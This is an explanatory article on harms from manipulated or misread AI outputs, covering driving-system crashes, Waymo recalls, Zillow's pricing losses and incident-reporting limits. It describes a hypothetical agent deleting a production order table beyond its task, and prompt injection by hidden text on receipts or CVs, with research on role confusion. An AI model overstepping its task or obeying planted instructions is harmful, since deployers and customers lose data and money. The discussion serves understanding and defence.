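# Real-world incidents from manipulated or misread AI outputs: business losses, safety failures and legal liability

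## How a model's output turns into harm

AI systems produce outputs such as prices, risk scores, alerts, text and commands to other programs. People and organisations act on those outputs, and some of the resulting actions have lost money, destroyed data, injured people or led to court cases. Documented cases include driving and pricing systems from 2018 to 2022, customer-service chatbots, and software agents in 2025 and 2026. Some began with a *manipulated output*, where an attacker changed what the system produced by altering its inputs, data, parameters or instructions. Others began with a *misread output*, where somebody relied on the output for more than it could support. Others were *failures without an attacker*, which are harmful outputs or actions that nobody tried to cause. These categories overlap because a misread output often involves no attacker.

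People often cite such cases as evidence that AI systems urgently need their own security tests, in addition to those companies already run on conventional code. The strength of that evidence depends on where the fault lay in each case, so it helps to trace the whole route from input to loss.

### From input to loss

A hypothetical online shop handles refund requests with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A customer sends a message with a receipt attached. The shop's software combines the message, the receipt, the order record and the refund policy into a single text, the prompt, and the model outputs "Approve, £40, item arrived broken." This output causes no harm until a decision is based on it. Either an employee reads it and clicks a button to pay the refund, or a second program pays it under a rule such as "pay anything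 below £100". If the customer's claim was false, the shop loses £40.

One organisation, the *developer*, built the AI system behind that payment, and another, the *deployer*, put it to use. Here the deployer is the shop. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the manual for a public archive of AI failures, makes nearly the same distinction, though its "deployer" can also be an individual user or an attacker who runs the system on purpose.

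A dishonest customer can tamper with the start of the chain by printing a line on the receipt, in white letters, that says to approve the claim in full. The employee can't see the line, but the model reads it. This is called *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, and the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides such a line in a CV. Someone with more access could instead edit the policy file, the past decisions the developer trains the model on, or the £100 threshold.

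People can misread a model's output without anyone being dishonest. For example, a model might add "confidence 0.9" to its answers, and a manager might take this to mean that nine in ten approved claims are genuine. She then stops the human checks, although nobody has compared the figure with actual outcomes. Or an assistant might tell a customer that she has ninety days to return a coat when the policy gives thirty. If she buys the coat on that understanding, the loss falls on her, and she may seek compensation from the shop, much as a passenger did from the airline in the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

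The shop then turns its assistant into an *AI agent*, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a shell (a window for typing commands to a computer), a browser or a wallet. An employee asks it to clear last week's duplicate requests. The agent instead deletes the entire order table in *production*, the live systems and data that the business and its customers depend on, although a test copy was available. The command ran before any person or program had a chance to refuse it. Nobody had planted an instruction or believed a false statement.

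The old remedy for this is *least privilege*, which means giving a person or program only the access its task requires. If the assistant can refund no more than the price of an order, and only to the card that paid for it, then it cannot delete the table or pay a stranger, no matter what text it receives. David C describes a stricter version from an online exchange between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022. Under their rule, a model that reads text from some party keeps only that party's privileges, so an assistant reading a stranger's email could do no more than the stranger could. Least privilege helps much less in the case of the ninety-day coat, where the damage came from a sentence the assistant was allowed to write.

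### Why a language model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Language models lack a defence that databases have against an older attack, SQL injection. In that attack, a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the database executes part of the text. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command's structure first and pass the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine cannot parse it as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this works because SQL has a grammar, while natural language has no grammar that separates commands from content. A language model receives one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next. Developers label parts of the stream, such as the user's words or material a tool fetched from outside, and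 train models to give the parts different authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined models' internal activity to find out why prompt injection works. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the label from that activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave the models text that sounded like a user but was labelled as tool output. In one model, the probe assigned a probability of 87.6% to "user" and 9.3% to "tool", so the text's style had counted for far more than its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data,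 the attack's success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Specialists disagree about whether this can be fixed. David C thinks there may never be a full fix like the one for SQL injection, and advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. The *Lifecycle* survey treats stronger separation as an open research direction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) questions whether separation is achievable and adds that it would not be enough, because false data can steer an agent that obeys no outside instruction. For example, a receipt with a forged total would mislead the refund assistant.

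### Harm that happened and harm that someone showed to be possible

A *realised harm* is a loss or injury that someone has suffered. A *demonstrated vulnerability* is a weakness that researchers have shown can be exploited, with no documented victim. If a security researcher gets £40 out of a copy of the refund assistant on her own machine, that is a demonstrated vulnerability, even if a thief could easily repeat it.

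Record-keepers try to distinguish weaknesses in AI systems from actual harm. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) separates vulnerability databases, which list weaknesses, from incident databases, which list what happened and to whom. The AI Incident Database uses the headline "Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms" as an example of something that is not an incident, because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. It calls this an "issue", while the OECD calls it a "hazard". A near harm falls between an issue and an incident, because something outside the system prevented the injury. In Atherton and McGregor's guide, a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power is a near harm, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually is not. A chatbot's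 wrong answer is usually not an incident either if nobody relies on it.

Headlines blur the difference between demonstrations and actual harm. The street-sign headline is accurate, but "can fool" is easily read as "has fooled", and a report of a demonstration against a well-known product uses the same brand name and verbs as a report of a theft. Automated record-keeping can make the same mistake. A December 2026 entry in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* combined real intrusions into Canadian government networks with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network. The machine-written justification described the simulated break-in as "realized harm". An earlier entry classified an outage of Microsoft services as an AI incident while noting that the company denied that AI had caused it.

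### How incidents come to light

Court records give the most detail about who relied on what, but a complaint contains only one side's allegations, and a settlement may end the case before a judge finds any facts. Regulators can often compel companies to hand over documents, though they tend to publish their findings long after the event. A company's own postmortem may include logs that no outsider could obtain, but the company chooses which ones to include and has a reputation to protect. Journalists are quickest to report an incident and often have to work from screenshots and interviews.

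Some laws now require AI incidents to be reported, but only in narrow circumstances. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these laws. The EU AI Act requires "serious incidents" to be reported within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise. California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced models, gives developers fifteen days, or 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, even if no one has been harmed. Neither law would require a company to report a mistaken refund. Deployers also do not always notice their own failures. The paper cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

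Two general collections record incidents that become public. One is the AI Incident Database, which collects news coverage and public submissions and groups all reports of one event under a single number. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026. An event qualifies if it involves harm or near harm that probably would have happened differently, or not at all, without the AI system. The editors record allegations without judging whether they are true.

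Most incidents added to the database have little to do with tampering or misplaced trust. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorted the 109 incidents added between February and April 2026 into groups that partly overlap. The largest group, with 22 incidents, was fraud using synthetic media, where the system typically produces just what its user wanted. Seven incidents involved agents and workflow tools that went wrong in ordinary use, and ten involved fake citations and similar failures in formal documents. A headline total of "AI incidents" therefore gives very little information about failures like those of the refund assistant.

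The OECD's monitor is larger and more automated. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which is broad enough to include a pricing model. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter, and another model writes the summaries. The OECD does not independently verify the entries. By the start of December 2026 the monitor held about 19,500 entries, roughly 500 more than in mid-November. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, merged the OECD's data with two other sets into 9,705 articles. Combining such collections adds less than it seems to, because all three rely on news media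 and define an incident differently. There are now also more specialised projects, such as the Agent Incident Registry and ROGUE-AI.

### The missing denominator

None of these sources can provide a failure rate. If newspapers reported twelve wrong payments by the refund assistant, the known error rate would be 1.2% for 1,000 requests but about one in 830,000 for ten million. Public reports almost never give the number of uses. The count of failures is also incomplete, and the OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that many incidents never become public. The collection rules also exclude most cases in which a built-in safeguard worked, so the record cannot show how often safeguards work. Without rates, nobody can tell whether the assistant makes errors more often than the clerks it replaced.

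Rising incident totals do not by themselves show that AI failures are becoming more frequent. TIME reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and attributed part of the growth to greater media attention. Editors also add older cases, such as the Balkan cases from 2023 and 2024 in Atherton's spring batch, which earlier searches had missed. The OECD has written of an exponential increase in incidents, but its monitor also shows that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Because that share is measured against news coverage, a fall could mean safer systems or simply more articles about AI investment. A well-documented case can still establish that a given failure happens outside the laboratory, how it happens, and what harm it caused. Estimating how often it happens requires other data, usually the deployer's own logs.

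### Who may have to answer for it

An entry in an incident database does not establish fault. Atherton and McGregor warn their editors that a system can be "implicated" without being defective and without its developer having broken any law. Liability depends on legal doctrines that vary by country and are mostly much older than AI.

*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care that breaches a duty of care and causes foreseeable harm. A shop that let an untested agent delete its customers' records might face a negligence claim.

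*Negligent misrepresentation* is liability for a careless false statement that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. It applies to the customer with the coat if a court finds it reasonable to believe a shop's chatbot.

*Product liability* makes the maker or seller of a defective product liable for the injury or damage it causes, in many legal systems without proof of carelessness. Under this rule, a claimant would pursue the developer more than the shop. Legal systems differ on whether software on its own counts as a product, but the question is easier when the software is built into a car.

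## 2018 to 2026: driving systems that misjudged the road

Road crashes are among the best-documented cases of an AI output leading to injury, because the cars log what their software computed and federal investigators can obtain the logs. A driving system labels the objects around the car, predicts where each will go, and sends commands to the steering and brakes. In an *automated driving system*, the software does all the driving, though a test car may carry an operator who can take over. In a *driver-assistance system*, such as Tesla's Autopilot, the software steers and controls the speed while the human driver remains responsible. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and oversees recalls.

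### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with no fixed label

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to show that the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead and the car was going 44 mph. The sensors tracked her from then on, but the software kept reclassifying her.

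| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
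| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for that type of object, such as following a lane. Each time it changed the woman's label, it discarded her earlier positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal either, so the software treated it as stationary. For about four seconds, the software did not predict that the woman walking across the road would enter the car's path. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design took no account of people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this and trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers. Operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones.

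At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and only hard braking could have helped. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking, which it called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the design allowed maximum braking only if that would avoid the collision entirely. It would not have, so the system sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually. The car was traveling at 39 mph when it hit her.

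The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Those results are probably optimistic, since the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

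That left the operator, who spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. Her video service account streamed a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its log shows no interaction near the time of the crash. The NTSB found that she had a clear view of the pedestrian and would probably have had time to avoid her or reduce the impact if she had been watching.

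The operator had already completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the loss of attention that occurs when people supervise a machine that usually works. Uber had made this more likely. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and it seldom reviewed the cabin videos, even though reviews had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. Uber also relied too much on her, having designed software that held back in an emergency so that she could act.

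The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The agency does not decide legal fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Arizona prosecutors declined to charge Uber and charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its label changes, and removed the one-second pause. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

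### San Francisco, 2023: the wrong kind of collision

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a self-driving taxi with no operator on board. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that owned the taxi, hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the software had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan before the Nissan struck her. The taxi then hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive, which cites the same analysis.

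The taxi stopped, and its software then classified the event as a side-impact collision. A frontal collision with a person called for an emergency stop, but the programmed response to a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane, which is sensible after a scrape between two cars because it clears the road. The taxi set off again with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet (Fortune, 2024). She survived, but pulling over caused her serious additional injuries. Exponent identified three errors, according to Carrier Management (2024): the system failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong.

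After the crash, Cruise's staff played, or tried to play, a video of it in meetings with regulators. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* recounts that transmission problems kept some regulators from seeing the car move off again, and that nobody from Cruise told them about it. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledged that one of the stated reasons was its failure to disclose the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash.

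Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, found no proof of an intent to mislead. It did find that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting press reports that blamed their car for the crash instead of the Nissan, according to IoT World Today. Smith (2024), a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that the firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions, so its findings need some caution. Independent analysts have had few other sources, and Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash for a safety-engineering conference, drew mostly on the Quinn Emanuel and Exponent reports. Press summaries are even less reliable. Luu compared five news stories with the Quinn Emanuel report and concluded that four were probably written by people who had not read it.

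Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The fines that followed were for what Cruise had told the authorities about the crash. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. Cruise also admitted filing a false report and paid $500,000 under an agreement with the Justice Department. California's utilities regulator fined the company $112,500, after Cruise (2024) had offered it a settlement that January.

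### Key Largo, 2019: a driver who expected the car to brake

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit an SUV parked on the shoulder and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

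McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in front of it. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. The car did not stop for an obstacle, but the machine's error is harder to isolate than in Tempe because the driver was pressing the accelerator. Much of the argument was therefore about why he had felt able to look away. The victims' lead lawyer told the jury that the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*.

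In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. The jury accepted that a developer can be partly to blame even when a driver misreads its system. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, which made up more than four-fifths of the total.

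Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to set the verdict aside, but she refused in February 2026, saying the trial evidence more than supported it. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026, lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber argues that the verdict stretches product liability into a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the verdict. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, if the court upholds liability, they want the punitive award limited to three times the compensation. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million.

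Under pressure from NHTSA, Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks that the driver is paying attention. Crashes continued after the update, and in April 2024 NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix was adequate. In October 2025 it opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, into reports that the more advanced Full Self-Driving software had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes.

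### Waymo's recalls, 2025 and 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Its problems with regulators in 2026 came mostly from cars breaking traffic rules without hitting anything. It has dealt with these problems through recalls. A software recall is a formal notice of a safety defect together with a fix, which the company usually sends to the cars wirelessly.

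The first of these recalls concerned school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta drove around one while students were getting off, and NHTSA opened an investigation that October. The agency noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably already happened.

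Waymo explained the cause in its NHTSA filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a bus would sometimes compute that it was in the bus's way and drive on past the stop arm. Such interactions between new code and older features are a familiar reason for engineers to repeat old tests after every update. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions, and said it had updated every car by 17 November 2025.

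Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the Austin school district had counted 23 violations by late January, some of them after the recall. The software was not to blame for every violation. On 12 January, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, according to the NTSB findings summarised in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

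In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal review of the fix, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents happened after Waymo declared the update complete. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour around buses and had received no citations since March. The public version of NHTSA's filing hides the total number of incidents, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell.

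Other recalls followed during 2026:

- **Flooded roads (May, 3,791 vehicles).** On a 40 mph road, an empty Waymo detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes an interim fix that keeps the cars away from places and weather where this is likely.
- **Freeway construction zones (June, 3,871 vehicles).** Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix in April. On 18 May seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.
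- **Closed freeway lanes (November, 4,488 vehicles).** Waymo had finished updating the cars for construction zones by 29 June. Between 1 October and 9 November it recorded another 11 incidents in closed lanes, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).
- **Police hand signals (November, the same 4,488 vehicles).** In May an officer waved a Waymo to a stop. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle.

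California barred Waymo from its freeways in November, and the company then halted freeway driving nationwide. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo had not finished a remedy for the closed-lane problem when it announced the recall. It had already completed the hand-signal update.

The June and November freeway recalls and the continuing school-bus violations suggest that fixing the cases engineers have studied may leave similar ones unfixed. A single fault can also affect many vehicles at once. A human driver's misunderstanding of a stop arm affects one vehicle, whereas Waymo's school-bus filing estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect.

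### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo's main answer to its critics is that its cars crash less often than human drivers. In December 2025 it claimed to have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). If that is right, it matters more to public safety than any of the recalls. The case of the Austin bus that six vehicles passed shows that human drivers also break this rule. Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do so before deciding on the school-bus recall.

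However, the figure comes from the company and depends on which human drivers and roads it chose for comparison. A count of injury crashes also omits violations in which nobody is hit, such as illegally passing a school bus, and most of regulators' complaints have been about these. Waymo's cars have also driven too few miles for a firm comparison of death rates. US roads see a little over one death for every 100 million miles driven. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and at two million a week it would have reached roughly 240 million by late November 2026. Average traffic would produce about three deaths over that distance.

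On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road near her elementary school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that according to its peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison covers only reactions after the child appeared, and a careful driver might already have been going slower than 17 mph. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened its investigation, NHTSA asks whether the car was being cautious enough beforehand, given the school drop-off time and the children, crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby.

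### Deliberate interference

None of the crashes and recalls above involved an attacker, but the outputs of driving systems can also be manipulated. The altered street signs that the AI Incident Database treats as an "issue" came from experiments in which researchers put stickers on a stop sign and an image classifier read it as a speed-limit sign. The experiments demonstrated a vulnerability in a classifier tested on its own. A complete driving system may have other information to check a sign against. Uber's test cars, for example, carried detailed maps that already included the signs along each route.

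In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco found a much cruder method that worked on the street. Placing a traffic cone on the bonnet of a Cruise or Waymo car made it stop until somebody took the cone away, and the activists needed no knowledge of the software. The companies temporarily lost the use of their cars and other traffic had to go around them, but stopping is usually the safer error. The potential for injury was far greater in May 2026, when Waymo's cars drove between cones that marked real lane closures.

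None of the crash reports, recall filings or court documents in these cases attributes an injury to someone deliberately deceiving a driving system. This is only limited evidence that no such injuries occurred, because a crash caused by a doctored sign could look like an ordinary recognition error unless an investigator examined the sign. The little information available on deliberate interference points to simpler acts such as vandalism. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a passing pedestrian vandalised it while it was stopped.

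## 2019 to 2025: pricing, advertising and trading models

When a pricing model goes wrong, the loss appears in the company's accounts, but outsiders learn the cause mostly from the company or from people who sue it, whereas federal investigators can often reconstruct what a car's software computed before a crash. Losses at three companies are better documented than most: Zillow, a property website; Unity, which makes software for games; and Two Sigma, which manages hedge funds. All three used *predictive models*, which estimate a number, such as a future house price, from patterns in past data. These estimates were used in purchases, bids and trades. Unlike language models, the models had no prompt that an attacker could write in and produced no text that a customer might believe.

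### Zillow Offers

In 2018 Zillow launched Zillow Offers, a service that bought houses for cash, renovated them and resold them. To price an offer, Zillow had to forecast what the house would sell for after renovation. It told investors that its experience with home-valuation algorithms gave it an advantage, and it aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month. These details come from a shareholder complaint, as summarised by a district judge in a ruling that Zillow (2026) attached to a petition to the US Supreme Court.

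In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). In mid-October it paused new offers for the rest of the year and blamed a labour shortage. Two weeks later, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), news broke that it was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion.

On 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying service. It wrote down its houses by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. Chief executive Rich Barton and finance chief Allen Parker said in a letter to shareholders, quoted by WRAL TechWire, that about 25% of the workforce would lose their jobs.

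Barton's stated reason was that house prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected, so a larger Zillow Offers would make its earnings too volatile. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* adds that Zillow had to forecast prices six months or more ahead, and that the business needed too much capital. The write-down works out to about $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter, or roughly 8% of the $400,000 average price at which Zillow was offering the 7,000 homes.

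### Why an unbiased price model can lose money

Because the owners choose which offers become purchases, the model's errors don't cancel out here, even if its forecasts are too low as often as they are too high. Unpredictable prices alone would not explain a loss.

Suppose every house in a town is worth $300,000, and the model's estimates are equally likely to be 5% too high or 5% too low. The company offers half the owners $315,000 and the other half $285,000. The average offer is right, so a statistician would call the model *unbiased*. But the owners know roughly what their houses are worth, and only those offered $315,000 accept. The company therefore overpays by $15,000 on every house it buys, and the low offers don't offset this because no one accepts them.

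Real owners know less than this, and some need to sell quickly. Say that 60% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones find a taker. Out of 100 offers of each kind, the company buys 60 houses for $15,000 too much and 20 for $15,000 too little, and the average overpayment across the 80 purchases is $7,500. If owners accept a share *h* of the high offers and a share *l* of the low ones, the average overpayment is

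$$\$15{,}000 \times \frac{h - l}{h + l}$$

This is zero only if owners accept low offers as readily as high ones. Economists call the effect adverse selection. Competition adds to the effect, because an owner with several offers usually takes the highest, which tends to come from the buyer whose model overestimated the most.

The overpayment also grows with the size of the errors. If they rise to plus and minus 10%, the model is still unbiased, but in the first version of the example each purchase costs $30,000 too much. This fits Zillow's statement that it had found its algorithm's error rate "far more volatile" than expected. The federal appeals court that later heard the shareholders' case quoted that statement.

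A buyer can protect itself by offering less than the model's estimate. With a 5% discount, the high offer in the example falls to $299,250 and the overpayment disappears. But most owners then have no reason to accept. The exceptions are those who will give up some money for a fast and certain sale, and a company that wants to buy 5,000 homes a month would struggle to reach that number from them alone.

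Zillow also faced forecast errors that were correlated across houses. It held houses for months, so if price growth in a city slowed after it had bought, all its forecasts for that city were too high. Buying more houses there would not average out the error.

Nobody outside Zillow can tell how much of the write-down came from selection rather than a change in the market. To separate the two, an analyst would need the model's errors on both refused and accepted offers. In either case, Zillow misread the model's output, because a model accurate enough to show homeowners an approximate value on a website may not be accurate enough to set purchase prices.

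### The claim that managers overrode the model

The shareholders who sued Zillow gave a different explanation. According to their complaint, Zillow Offers was behind its competitors by early 2021, so the company started "Project Ketchup" to catch up. Until then, an algorithm and pricing analysts had set the offers. Under the project, purchasing managers added "overlays" that raised the algorithm's price by up to 7%. The number of homes Zillow bought more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow publicly attributed the increase to strong demand and better pricing models, including a new version of the Zestimate, its published estimate of a home's value.

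The example of the $300,000 houses shows what such an overlay could do.

| Offer | When the model is 5% too high | When the model is 5% too low | Average overpayment per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the model's estimate | $315,000, accepted | $285,000, refused | $15,000 |
| With a 7% overlay | $337,050, accepted | $304,950, accepted | $21,000 |

The overlay raises even the low offers above $300,000, so every owner accepts. The company buys twice as many houses and overpays by more on average. The exact doubling comes from the example's round numbers and is not evidence about Zillow, but it shows how an overlay could look like a success if managers judged it by the number of purchases.

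The complaint also alleges that Project Ketchup cut the work Zillow gave to renovation contractors and the rates it paid them. Many contractors scaled back or turned down jobs, unrenovated houses piled up, and Zillow paid to hold them while the market slowed. Zillow attributed its low sales that quarter mainly to a lack of capacity to renovate and resell houses.

No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true. Zillow does seem to have used overlays, since it argued on appeal that it had not revealed its use of them until 9 and 17 November 2021. Their size and effect are less certain. The allegations are also compatible with Barton's account, because a company can make a poor forecast and then add 7% to it. But the common account that Zillow's algorithm ruined the company rests largely on Zillow's own explanation, which blamed unpredictable prices. That was more comfortable for its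 managers than blaming their own overrides.

### The shareholder suit

Zillow's share price fell 32% over two days in November 2021, and a shareholder sued later that month. Shareholders alleged that Zillow had inflated its share price by describing its pricing and operations too favorably. Like the fines that Cruise paid, the claim concerned what the company had said about its system.

Zillow's lawyers replied that the company had disclosed the risks of a new business that did not work out, according to KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*. They also argued that it had claimed only "progress" on its models, not accuracy. Real Estate News' *Heavy-hitters back Zillow's SCOTUS petition in securities case* (2026) reports a further argument that press and analyst reports had quantified Zillow's forecasting problems seven times without moving the share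 price. In September 2025, the appeals court let the case continue as a class action, reasoning that the November 2021 announcements had revealed new information about how badly the pricing was going.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal in October 2026. On 28 October the company agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash without admitting wrongdoing, Stempel (2026) reported in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*. Insurance would cover about $48 million of that. The agreement needs a judge's approval, and Hagens Berman (2026), the shareholders' law firm, said it would ask for preliminary approval next. In its results a week later, Zillow (2026) recorded a cost of $165 million after insurance, more than its net loss for the quarter. If the judge approves the settlement, no trial will establish whether the model or the managers caused more of the damage.

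### Unity's advertising tool

Unity is best known for its software for building video games, but it also earns money by placing advertisements in them. Its Audience Pinpointer tool uses machine learning and real-time user data to set a bid each time a game requests an advertisement, according to the market commentary *Story Stocks*.

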